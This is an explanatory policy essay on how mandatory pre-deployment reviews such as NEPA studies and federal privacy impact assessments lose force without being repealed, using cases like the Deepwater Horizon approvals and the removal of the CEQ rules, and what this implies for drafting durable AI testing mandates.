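# Why mandatory pre-deployment reviews of technology get hollowed out, and how to make them durable

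## What a mandatory pre-deployment review is and how it can weaken without repeal

A mandatory pre-deployment review is a legal duty to study the effects of a technology or project before putting it to use. US federal agencies have had two such duties for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires them to study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires them to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they use new technology to collect identifiable data about the public. Proposals to require tests of artificial intelligence (AI) before its release follow the same pattern.

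Both laws remain in force. That does not guarantee that anyone carries out the study, or finishes it while the decision is still open.

Reviews of this kind share six steps:

1. A trigger, the event that brings the duty into play, such as the purchase of a database.
2. A screening decision, in which an official settles whether the case needs a full study, a short one or none.
3. The study itself.
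4. The sign-off, the formal decision that the review is complete or that the case needs none.
5. Publication.
6. A way to challenge the result, usually in court.

The screening decision matters as much as the study, since a case that stops there leaves outsiders with little or nothing to read.

### A power line under NEPA

Suppose a utility asks a federal land agency for permission to run a new power line across 25 miles of public land. Under the rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the agency would first check its categorical exclusions, which the Code defines as classes of action that an agency has decided normally have no significant effect on the environment. If the utility had asked only to replace some old poles, the agency might have had an exclusion for that, or adopted one from another agency, and could have approved the work without a study.

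A new line doesn't fit any exclusion, and nobody yet knows whether it would harm the eagles that nest along the route. When the significance of an effect is unknown, the agency must write an environmental assessment, a "concise public document" of at most 75 pages, due within a year unless the agency extends the deadline. If the assessment leads to a finding of no significant impact, the agency goes on to its decision. Otherwise, the project needs the full study.

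Here the assessment finds a large nesting ground in the path of the line, so the agency moves to the third level, the environmental impact statement. It announces the study, asks the public for comments, and consults other agencies with relevant expertise, in this case wildlife officials. Under section 102 of Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), as it now stands, the statement must cover the project's foreseeable effects and unavoidable harms. It must also compare feasible alternatives, including doing nothing, and identify any resources that the project would use up permanently. The agency has two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for an extraordinarily complex project, excluding appendices. It may let the utility draft the document under supervision, but it must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for the contents. It then publishes the statement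 and makes its decision, and it may approve the line on the original route.

The real review disputed in the Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) followed much the same order. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line into an oil-producing basin. The Board issued a draft statement that October, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, issued in August 2021, had more than 3,600 pages (Congress added the page limits two years later). The Board approved the railway in December 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Board in May 2025.

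### A tip-line database under the privacy rules

A purchase or a new design usually triggers a PIA. Section 208 requires one before an agency develops or buys technology that collects, keeps or shares information in identifiable form, and before it starts a new electronic collection that puts the same questions to ten or more people. Bolten (2003), the director of the White House budget office (OMB), set the working rules in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, which covers when agencies must write a PIA, what to put in it and who may approve it.

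Suppose an office within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants a database of calls to a tip line, with each caller's name and number. The office begins with a screening form called a privacy threshold analysis (PTA). Section 208 does not mention this form; agencies devised it themselves. The Department of Commerce's *Privacy Impact Assessments* also describes a questionnaire of the same name. Under DHS's official guidance, *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2010), the form goes first to the privacy office of the component (the agency within DHS that wants the system) and then to the department's central Privacy Office for approval. If the database held only daily call totals, the form would record that it needs no PIA, and the review would end.

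This database needs a privacy impact assessment (PIA) because names and phone numbers identify people. The DHS template covers the office's legal authority, what information it will hold and why, notice to callers, retention, sharing, error correction and auditing. The department's Chief Privacy Officer approves the finished PIA, and DHS posts it online. Because staff will look callers up by number, DHS must also publish a system of records notice under the Privacy Act of 1974, and the public gets 30 days to comment on that notice. Section 208 of the E-Government Act provides no comment period for the PIA.

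Two of Bolten's rules give the PIA some influence over the decision. The official who approves the PIA cannot be the one buying the system or the one who conducted the assessment. The PIA must also identify the choices the agency made as a result of the assessment, so a reader can check whether it changed anything. But the statute requires agencies to publish the PIA only "if practicable" and lets them waive publication for security reasons.

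A PTA can also end with a finding that an older PIA already covers the new system. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* of a web form for reporting computer break-ins is an ordinary example. The component's privacy office received the analysis in July 2024. In September the central Privacy Office ruled that two existing PIAs covered the form, and it made the ruling valid for three years.

### A duty to study and a duty to reach a safe result

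Neither procedure requires an agency to choose the safer option. The Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and contrasted it with later laws, such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, that limit what people may do. Any law that keeps the power line out of the nesting ground will be of this second kind.

For AI, a duty to study might require a developer to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to report the findings before release. A duty to reach a safe result would forbid releasing the model if the test showed that it could help. A bill can contain both, but drafters should know which duty each provision imposes, because the two fail in different ways.

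A duty to study can influence decisions. An official who reads about the eagles may move the line, and an opponent who reads about them may organize or sue. But the duty loses this force if the study arrives after the decision, omits inconvenient findings or is never made public. A limit on results is harder to weaken unnoticed, because a breach such as polluted water can be discovered even if nobody wrote a report, though officials can still decline to enforce the limit.

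Even a timely, public privacy impact assessment may do little more than inform. In FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the assessment for a system named Helix "valuable as a disclosure, but pretty weak as an actual check". Helix combines surveillance video, facial recognition and license plate data around sites such as the White House. Most of the remedies in the assessment were internal, such as training and limits on staff access. This weakness is in the original design of the requirement, and it would exist even if every agency complied in full.

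### Telling hollowing out from repeal and simplification

A review is hollowed out when it loses its practical effect while the law requiring it stays in force. Critics sometimes claim this has happened after any change they dislike, so it helps to have tests that an outsider can run.

Open repeal changes the text of the law through a public act that ends the duty and has a date and a responsible body. The removal of NEPA's general regulations is a clear example. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register with replies to public comments, though the statute behind the regulations still stands. People who regret a repeal of this kind can see that it happened and know whom to blame.

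Honest simplification makes the study lighter where the stakes are low and leaves it intact where they are high. The test is whether the riskiest systems the law covers still get the full study before use. Bolten allowed a checklist for simple databases that hold routine information and have few users, but asked for more extensive analysis of major systems. On paper, that passes the test. A categorical exclusion also passes if the actions it covers are minor, but it hollows out the review once an agency extends it to actions with serious effects. A tester therefore has to look at what the agency has actually excluded.

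The most useful test for hollowing out compares the date officials finished the study with the date the system went into use. If the law still requires the study to come first but the system went into use before the study was finished, the review could not have affected the launch.

A DHS program called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) shows how this happens. About 1,200 government agencies use it to check people's immigration status or citizenship. In 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, opened it to searches by Social Security number, bulk uploads and checks of voter rolls. These features were already live on September 11, 2025, when USCIS's privacy office completed DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026) for the changes. The office wrote that the existing PIA and records notice did not cover the changes, and that SAVE was therefore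 "not in compliance". On the same form, it ticked the box for a system in compliance "with interim coverage", valid for three months. DHS's central Privacy Office had received drafts of the updated PIA and notice one day earlier.

The privacy office openly acknowledged the problem and attached a plan with target dates for publishing both updates. But by then SAVE could already look up citizens born in the United States, a group it had not covered before, and DHS had not yet published an updated assessment of how the change affected them.

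One late assessment may be a lapse, so it takes a pattern to show that a review has been hollowed out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) cites a survey of 24 agencies by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Only six agencies said they always started privacy impact assessments (PIAs) early enough to influence the system. EPIC is hardly neutral, having sued several agencies over missing PIAs, but the survey relies on the agencies' own answers, which are more likely to overstate their compliance than understate it.

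EPIC also describes an Immigration and Customs Enforcement program that tracked immigrants with ankle monitors and phone apps. The program ran for nearly 20 years without its own PIA, on the argument that an assessment of another system covered it. The finding for the computer break-in form also relied on an existing PIA, and it looks unremarkable. An outsider who sees "covered by existing PIA" has to read the older document to tell whether the finding is sound or merely convenient.

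Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a review came before deployment because the deployment date is not public. When the PIA for Helix appeared, the Secret Service told FedScoop that the system was not necessarily new, and did not answer directly when asked when it had first deployed it. FedScoop also found that DHS had posted or updated only a handful of PIAs in 2026 by that point. The low count is a warning sign, but it does not show how many systems went without an assessment. DHS may have launched fewer systems, which would require fewer assessments.

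Officials can open this gap between law and practice by four main routes:

- Reorganization moves, merges or abolishes the office that does the reviewing, so that the duty survives with nobody to carry it out.
- Categorical exclusions take whole classes of action out of the full study in advance, and an agency can widen the classes.
- Delegation hands the review or its sign-off to another body, often the one that wants the technology.
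- A leadership change puts the review under someone who can let it lapse, or approve whatever arrives, without altering a single rule.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

NEPA and the PIA both have long records, and according to EPIC, the PIA was modeled on the environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that orders from Presidents Carter, Trump and Biden each led to changes in NEPA's regulations, and that a second Trump order led to their removal. Anyone drafting an AI mandate has to expect similar changes, because the administration that signs the law will not be the one carrying it out ten years later. The PIA's record is also useful because it already concerns software, which agencies alter after launch more readily than anyone alters a railway.

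The comparison is weakest on who bears the duty. NEPA and section 208 bind government agencies, whereas an AI mandate would mostly bind companies. NEPA also affects outsiders who need federal money or permission, as the Utah counties did, but the agency is still the one that must do the study. The need for a permit gives the agency an opportunity to ask questions. If a developer can release a model without a permit, the mandate has to create that opportunity.

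Some of the differences favor an AI mandate. When DHS reviews its own database, it is judging a system it wants, while a regulator reviewing a company's model has a smaller stake in the launch. A legislature can also fine a company that skips a review, but section 208 contains no penalty for an agency that does. Other differences work against an AI mandate. A company can claim trade secrets, withhold access to its model or sue the regulator, and the public's right to request an agency's records doesn't extend to a company's internal records.

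The two records are most useful for understanding the government's side of an AI mandate. A public office would have to receive the test results, screen the cases and sign them off, and it would be as vulnerable to reorganization or a new director as a privacy office is. The comparison is direct for AI that agencies buy for their own use, since Helix, including its facial recognition, went through the same PIA process as a tip-line database would.

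## Choosing the legal footing: statute, regulation, executive order or guidance

A review mandate in the US federal system can take four main legal forms. Congress can pass a statute. An agency can issue a regulation, which has the force of law. The president can sign an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. An agency can also publish guidance, which explains to staff how to proceed but usually doesn't bind the agency in court.

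Most mandates use more than one of these legal forms, and a strong form can depend on a weaker one for its authority. The government-wide NEPA rules were regulations and lasted more than 46 years. But CEQ's claimed authority to bind other agencies with them came from an executive order, and when a president revoked that order, CEQ rescinded the rules.

### How the NEPA rules disappeared

Congress set up CEQ as an advisory body in the 1970 statute. Agencies had to consult it while they worked out their own review procedures, but the statute did not give it the power to make rules for them. President Nixon ordered CEQ to issue guidelines, which it published in 1970 and revised twice. In 1977 President Carter issued Executive Order 11991, which directed CEQ to issue regulations and the agencies to comply with them. CEQ published the regulations in 1978, changed one provision in 1986, and made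 almost no other changes until 2020.

In 1989 the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), Alan Hill, asked a Senate subcommittee for statutory authority, because CEQ's rules rested solely on an executive order and "those are always subject to challenge". The chairman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked Congress to write Carter's order into law. Congress never did. When it amended NEPA in 2023, it copied parts of CEQ's rules into the statute but gave CEQ no power to issue them. CEQ's 2026 final rule cites the 1989 hearing as proof that Congress had long known CEQ lacked statutory authority.

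In November 2024, a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled on a suit that environmental groups had brought against the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Park Service for approving air tours over parks in California's Bay Area. Two of the three judges concluded that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) could not issue binding rules at all. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, they reasoned that CEQ's power came from the president rather than Congress, and that a president cannot delegate rulemaking power in this way. Neither side had raised the point, and the third judge, Chief Judge Srinivasan, objected that it was not properly before the court.

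The Congressional Research Service (2025) briefed members of Congress on the ruling in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* five days before President Trump returned to office.

In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, both sides asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on January 31, 2025. The law firm Goldberg Segalla attributes the refusal to the narrowness of the rule in dispute, which only gave agencies the option of relying on a categorical exclusion. The outcome therefore did not depend on whether the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) could bind anyone. Days later, a federal district court in North Dakota also found that CEQ lacked authority, in *Iowa v. CEQ*, several states' challenge to the 2024 version of the rules. An appeals court vacated that decision in July 2025 because the dispute had become moot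 before the appeal was heard.

Neither case removed the rules. President Trump had already started removing them on January 20, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14154, which revoked Carter's order and gave the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) 30 days to propose rescinding its regulations. On February 25, CEQ published an interim final rule, which lets an agency skip the usual proposal stage but still take comments. Comments were due by March 27, and the rules ended on April 11, 81 days after Trump signed the order.

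CEQ received about 108,000 submissions on the removal of its NEPA rules. About 90,000 were form letters, and CEQ counted 457 unique submissions. Some commenters argued that states had built their own reviews around the federal rules and that different procedures at every agency would lead to lawsuits. Some asked CEQ to wait until the agencies had new procedures ready, but it replied that their existing procedures would cover the interim. CEQ repeatedly answered the larger objections by saying that without Carter's order it had no authority to keep the rules, and therefore no discretion, whatever harm the removal might do. It gave the same reason for not running a NEPA review of the removal. The final rule of January 8, 2026 adopted the interim rule without changes.

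That answer matters more to a drafter than the courts' rulings. If Congress had written that CEQ "shall issue regulations", CEQ could not have called removing its rules compulsory. It would have had to keep some rules in force and defend any cuts on their merits. A hostile administration could still have rewritten the rules, but earlier rewrites had been slow. The first Trump administration took almost three years, from an executive order in August 2017 to new rules in July 2020, and the Biden administration needed more than three years to finish replacing those.

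### What survived

NEPA remained in force, and agencies still had to study significant effects and compare alternatives. Each agency's own procedures also remained in force at first, because CEQ had removed only the rules that applied to all agencies. CEQ told agencies to keep using their own procedures until they had revised them, except where those procedures conflicted with the amended statute or the new order.

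The revisions came quickly. On July 3, 2025 six departments and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published changes, and all but FERC put theirs into effect at once. The tracker kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, in Harvard EELP's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026), lists who ended up on which footing:

- The Department of Agriculture cut back its regulations but kept its revised procedures in a rule. FERC also kept rules, and added a staff manual.
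- Interior and Energy rescinded part of their regulations and now rely mostly on guidance.
- The Army, Navy and Air Force rescinded their rules outright, and a guidance document for the whole Defense Department took their place. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits to outsiders, wrote new rules.
- Commerce issued new procedures and took no comments on them.

The content of the procedures changed along with their legal footing. Harvard EELP reports that the new procedures generally limit public comment and the kinds of effects an agency must analyze, and make it optional to publish a draft environmental impact statement. In the Utah railway case, the public had a draft to comment on. Under the new procedures, an agency could skip publishing a draft and still comply with its own guidance.

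The Environmental Protection Agency moved more slowly, perhaps simply because it was in no hurry. In June 2026, 17 months after the president's order, it was proposing what it called "minor changes" to its procedures (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

In *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026), the environmental law scholar Dan Farber judged that three years of changes had dramatically weakened NEPA by October 2026. The statute survives, but Farber adds that advocates of faster permits still rank weakening it further among their top priorities.

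### Who can undo each footing

| Footing | Who can undo it | How fast | Notice the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto | Usually months or years, but days if attached to a bill that has to pass | A public bill, sometimes buried in a much larger one |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it; a court can also strike it down | One to three years for a full rewrite, weeks if the agency claims an exception | Normally a published proposal, a comment period and written replies |
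| Executive order | Any sitting president | The same day | None required |
| Guidance | The office that issued it, or its superiors | The same day | Usually none |

The table describes each footing on its own, but a rule that depends on another is only as durable as the weaker of the two. CEQ's regulations rested on an executive order from President Carter, so a later president could remove their basis with one signature, even though they had gone through public comment and appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations. President Trump revoked Carter's order on the same day as Executive Order 14110, the main federal order on AI.

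Privacy impact assessments have a similar but less visible flaw. Section 208 requires agencies to write them, but the two rules that give them some influence come only from the White House budget office's 2003 guidance. One rule covers who may approve an assessment, and the other covers recording the choices it led to. A later budget director could drop both by memo, without any change to section 208. The screening form has even less legal support, since agencies invented it.

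Statutes can be weakened too. In 2023, Congress amended NEPA through a bill raising the federal debt limit, which was signed less than a week after it was introduced. Courts can also narrow a statute's practical effect without changing its text, as the Supreme Court did in the Utah case when it told judges to defer to agencies. Scheffler (2024) found the same vulnerability in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with hardly anyone noticing. Scheffler attributes this partly to a trade-off between enacting a law and entrenching it, since concessions that help a bill pass can make the law easier to dismantle.

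If sponsors of an AI mandate have to give something up, covering fewer models would reduce the mandate's durability less than moving the duty itself from the statute into guidance.

### What the survival data add

Political scientists have tried to measure how much protection a statute gives, although they have studied agencies and programs rather than review duties. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the government's annual manual to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, then estimated what made a surviving agency more likely to end in any given year. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared outright or lost its name, place and function together, even if another body took over some of its work.

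By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies, or 59 percent, no longer existed. (The article gives 62 percent, which does not match its own count.) Agencies that Congress had created by statute ended at about half the rate of those set up by executive action. An agency's risk of ending rose by about 67 percent under a president from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress.

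In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested which features of an agency's design were associated with a longer life. Agencies created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as otherwise similar agencies that were not. The model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so this multiplier is e raised to the power of the coefficient for statutory creation, 0.49.

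| Design feature | Share of agencies with it | Multiplier on expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 14% | 1.5 (weak evidence) |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 5% | 3.2 |
| Outside the White House's normal budget review | 9% | 4.1 |

In Lewis's simulations, an agency created by statute was 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive 50 years than one created by the executive. All else equal, boards and commissions lasted about half as long as agencies with a single head. They outlasted other agencies only when they also had fixed terms and limits on how many members could come from one party.

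Two mechanisms could explain the pattern. Ending a statutory agency generally takes an act of Congress, which is hard to get. An agency that presidents cannot easily steer may also stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, giving Congress less reason to end it. Lewis assumes the second mechanism rather than demonstrating it, because nobody has a common measure of policy across hundreds of agencies.

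These numbers deserve some caution because Congress may protect the agencies it was always going to keep. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and for divided government at its founding, which helps but can't rule this out. The categories with the largest multipliers are also small. For example, only 23 agencies had party limits.

The bigger problem for this subject is that the studies count whether agencies survive, and an agency can survive for decades while its review work weakens. CEQ, for example, is a statutory body that outlived its own rules. The findings are therefore good evidence about the reviewing office but only indirect evidence about the review.

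*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. It tracked spending and distinguished programs that died from those that Congress merged or restructured. Programs were more likely to end or shrink when the party makeup of Congress had moved far from that of the Congress that enacted them. A mandate that passes on a party-line vote is therefore likely to be most vulnerable when the majority changes, even if it is well drafted.

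An agency's risk of being shut down can rise before it falls. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predicted this pattern by modeling politicians as learning about an agency before deciding whether to end it. Data on agencies from 1946 to 1997 fit the prediction. Surviving its first couple of years therefore doesn't show that a testing office will last.

### How much detail to put in the statute

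Even if statutes last longest, putting everything in one has a drawback, because details go out of date, and in AI they do so quickly. A statute that names a particular benchmark, or sets a threshold in computing power, can end up exempting the riskiest models because developers have found ways to build them with less computing power. Officials would then have to apply a test they know is obsolete, or quietly ignore it. Ignoring it is dangerous in its own right, because staff who ignore one obsolete clause for good reasons will find it easier to ignore the next.

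NEPA is some evidence for keeping the statute short. Its central sentence, which requires a detailed statement for major federal actions with significant effects, has been in force since 1970 and has applied to projects nobody had in mind then. But that brevity also left most of the working procedure to CEQ, where a president could remove it.

A statute that borrows its detail from another document is vulnerable if that document is withdrawn. Dozens of federal statutes cite CEQ's old rules, which are no longer in the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress used them to define "environmental assessment" in a 2015 transport law, and a 2016 water law made them the standard for reviews by the Army Corps. Commenters argued that Congress had thereby endorsed CEQ's power to issue the rules. CEQ disagreed, saying that each law had at most adopted the terms as they stood on the day it passed. Any drafter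 who cites an outside standard, such as a testing protocol from a standards body, should specify whether the law means the version of a given date or the current version, and what applies if the standard disappears.

The rules are better divided by how quickly each part goes out of date. The statute should require testing before release, name the office that must receive the results, and require independent sign-off and publication, because none of these depends on the state of the technology. The list of dangerous capabilities to test for, the thresholds and the test methods belong in regulations, which the statute should order a named agency to issue by a fixed date. Guidance can cover forms and worked examples, which matter less if they are lost.

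Two further clauses would close the gaps that NEPA's history exposed. One would keep existing regulations in force until replacements take effect, so that an agency could not repeal them and leave nothing in their place. The other would set a minimum test in the statute, to apply whenever no valid regulation exists. That test will become outdated, but it only has to be good enough that nobody gains much by blocking the regulations. Neither clause can stop an agency from issuing weak replacements.

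### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or program on a set date unless Congress renews it. This is appealing for AI because a mandate written today will rest on guesses about systems that don't exist yet. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, makes a more general case in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*. It argues that Congress rarely evaluates most programs, that many overlap, and that programs often keep receiving money after their legal authorization has lapsed. The group supports a bill under which a bipartisan commission would examine agencies in turn and recommend whether to continue, reorganize or eliminate them.

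Automatic expiry reverses the main advantage of a statute, which is that opponents of a review ordinarily have to assemble a majority to end it. With a sunset clause, they only have to stop supporters from assembling a majority to renew it, and a crowded legislative calendar may be enough to prevent renewal. If Berry, Burden and Howell are right, the chance of renewal also depends heavily on which party holds Congress in the year the clause expires.

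The history of presidential reorganization plans suggests that the default matters, because whoever has to act is at a disadvantage. For much of the period from 1945 to 1984, presidents could send Congress plans to merge or abolish agencies, and a plan took effect unless Congress acted to stop it. Congress exempted some agencies from this power. Of the exempt agencies created after 1946, Lewis found only one that ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. One case is too few to support a precise estimate, and the exempt group included cabinet departments, which are hard to abolish anyway.

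A commission that only recommends, like the one in the bill the taxpayers' group supports, avoids most of this danger because nothing lapses if Congress ignores its recommendations. An AI mandate could likewise require an outside review of the whole law every three years or so, with a public report to Congress, while the duty to test continued regardless. Expiry dates would apply only to the technical rules. If the agency missed the deadline for updating its list of tests, the old list would stay in force and the agency would have to publish its reasons for the delay.

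## Deciding what must be reviewed: thresholds and categorical exclusions

Officials approve most federal actions under NEPA by matching them to a categorical exclusion, without an environmental assessment or environmental impact statement. The list of exclusions therefore determines the outcome of more cases than the rules about what a study must contain. An AI mandate will need a similar list, because no office can fully evaluate every small model update.

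### How agencies create, borrow and apply exclusions

Federal agencies have more than 2,000 categorical exclusions. The current procedure comes from *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), a guidance memo that the Council on Environmental Quality sent to agency heads in April.

A utility might want to replace some old poles on public land. To exclude such jobs from detailed environmental review, the land agency first compiles a "substantiation record", which is evidence that replacing poles normally has no significant effect. The evidence may come from past assessments that found no significant impact, another agency's similar exclusion, published research or the judgment of experienced staff. The agency then consults the Council on Environmental Quality, typically for 30 days, and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. The exclusion should state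 its limits, such as a maximum length of line.

Since 2023 an agency can also adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. It must consult the agency that wrote the exclusion, tell the public which one it plans to use, and record the adoption. It doesn't have to invite comments or consult CEQ. If the original agency later withdraws the exclusion, the adopting agency may keep using it as long as the reasoning behind it still holds.

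When the utility applies, an official checks that the job fits the exclusion and then looks for "extraordinary circumstances", facts that could make a normally harmless action harmful. An eagle's nest on one of the poles might count. The official can find that the work won't significantly harm the eagles, have the utility change the job (perhaps by waiting until the nest is empty), or order an assessment. The nest doesn't rule out the exclusion by itself unless the agency's procedures make it do so, but an official who still applies the exclusion must briefly record why.

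CEQ interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". Because this is a test of frequency, a category can pass even if a few of its actions could do enormous damage. Only the check for extraordinary circumstances can then catch those actions.

### What the counts show

Nobody has a complete count of categorical exclusions. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies do not routinely track them, and its *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) gives only an estimate from the Council on Environmental Quality that exclusions make up about 95 percent of NEPA reviews.

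The best count of reviews by type covers projects funded by the 2009 stimulus law, because Congress required regular reports on them. Agencies had completed 192,707 reviews by the end of September 2011, according to the White House's *Council on Environmental Quality Reports 99.9 Percent of Environmental Reviews Completed* (2011). More than 184,700 of those, or about 96 percent, were exclusions. About 7,100 were assessments, and 841 projects had full impact statements.

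The stimulus law required agencies to use the shortest review that applied, which may have raised the share. *The Ninth Report on the National Environmental Policy Act Status and Progress* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2011) shows that units of the Agriculture Department accounted for more than half of all exclusions to that point. The figures count reviews rather than projects, and some agencies covered many projects with one review while others split a single project among several.

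A newer count comes from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that favors building clean energy faster. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) used a federal laboratory's collection of NEPA documents, most of them from 2000 to 2025, and found that 91 percent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were exclusions. The collection has reasonably complete records of exclusions only for the Energy Department and the Bureau of Land Management, so those two agencies led nearly 98 percent of the reviews. Exclusions made up 96 percent of the Energy Department's reviews and 87 percent of the Bureau's, and the combined figure does not represent the whole government.

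We should expect high shares like these if exclusions work as intended. CEQ's examples of excludable work include payroll processing and surveys, where a study would find nothing. If every excluded stimulus project had needed an assessment, agencies would have had to write about 27 times as many assessments as they did. In Zapatka and Landau's data on low-carbon energy, an assessment takes roughly a year, while an exclusion takes days or weeks. The same staff also have to handle the dangerous projects. If they had to write a study of every project, they would probably write most of the studies from a template.

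There is some evidence that the sorting works. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a fuller review, but they warn that counting exclusions does not measure whether officials chose them correctly. An agency that excludes 95 percent of its projects because they are trivial would report the same share as one whose 95 percent includes its riskiest projects. The approvals for the Macondo oil well would add only six exclusions to a count of many thousands.

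### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, in almost 5,000 feet of water, killing eleven workers. Its crew had been temporarily closing off Macondo, an exploratory well the rig was drilling for BP. The legal scholars Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman put the spill at nearly five million barrels of oil over 86 days.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had done some environmental review. In 2007 it completed an impact statement for its national leasing program, another for a group of lease sales in the Gulf, and an assessment for the sale that included BP's site. When BP asked to drill this well, MMS applied two categorical exclusions to the exploration plan and a revision of it, and four to drilling permits. MMS approved the last permit on April 15, 2010, the day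 BP submitted it and five days before the explosion.

The Council on Environmental Quality investigated these reviews that summer. Its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) reconstructs who looked at what, but because of the litigation over the spill, it does not judge whether any single review was adequate.

The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The exclusion for exploration plans did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or "new or unusual technology". Members of the public pointed out these exceptions to CEQ. But the exclusion gave no depth in feet and named no technologies, so MMS staff had to decide what still counted as untested. By 2010 companies had drilled more than 3,700 wells in over 1,000 feet of water, at least 330 of them by 1986. After so many wells,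 officials could easily see deepwater drilling as routine even as it became more complex.

Reviewers at the MMS regional office applied the exclusion to BP's plan. They checked how normal operations would affect fixed features such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyze a spill at this site, because the earlier impact statements had dealt with spills.

But those statements treated spills in general terms. The statement for the Gulf lease sales called large spills "low-probability events" but estimated a 69 to 86 percent chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over 40 years. Both can be true, since the risk from any one well is small and there are many wells. In estimating the odds, MMS left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked for nine months after a blowout in 1979, because it was outside US waters. An MMS assessment from 2000 had warned that stopping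 a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days and recommended more research.

BP's exploration plan projected a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the average rate of the actual spill. Another section of MMS compared that figure with BP's cleanup capacity, but nobody included the figure in the environmental review. The reviewers relied instead on the broad studies, which were too general to describe BP's well.

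The law also gave MMS 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. Staff who cannot finish an assessment in that time have a strong reason to decide that an exclusion applies. The administration asked Congress to extend the deadline, and CEQ noted that the agency could meanwhile refuse to start the 30-day period until an application was complete.

After CEQ's report, Interior limited offshore exclusions to activities with little environmental risk, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs CX use offshore in wake of CEQ report*. Interior also planned to write assessments for deepwater exploration plans and required companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios. Some offshore plans still get their own assessment. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Finding of No Significant Impact* for one Gulf plan follows such an assessment under rules from February 2026, but one case can't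 establish the general practice.

A fuller study might not have prevented the blowout, but it could have shown the official who approved the plan the worst-case figure, with time to ask whether anyone could stop a leak that large.

### The 2010 guidance and its replacement

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had proposed government-wide guidance on exclusions two months before the explosion. The final version, *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies on Establishing, Applying, and Revising* (2010), came out that December and cited Macondo as a case in which technology had changed but the exclusion had not. CEQ rescinded it in April 2026 when it issued the current memo. Neither document has the force of law, but the 2010 guidance explained CEQ regulations that were then in force.

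| Point | 2010 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on a new exclusion | Required by CEQ's regulations | Optional, unless another law requires it |
| CEQ's part | Had to confirm in writing that the exclusion conformed to NEPA | Confirms in writing that consultation has ended |
| Past findings of no significant impact, used as evidence | Only if monitoring or other evidence had borne them out | Acceptable, with later data considered where available |
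| Another agency's exclusion | Could support a new exclusion, but agencies could not use it directly | Agencies can adopt it without public comment or CEQ consultation |
| Test for the category | No significant effects, "individually or cumulatively" | "Normally" no significant effects |
| Large projects | No exclusion for one segment of a larger action | Several exclusions can together cover one action, with a single written finding for the whole |
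| Extraordinary circumstances | Each agency's procedures determined whether their presence alone forced a study | Presence alone does not block an exclusion unless the agency's procedures say so, and the agency may alter the project to avoid harm |
| Re-examining old exclusions | At least every seven years | No schedule |

Some of these changes came from Congress, which in 2023 wrote the word "normally" into the statute and allowed agencies to adopt each other's exclusions. The two documents are fairly close on extraordinary circumstances, since CEQ already agreed in 2010 that the likely harm to a protected species could matter more than the species' presence.

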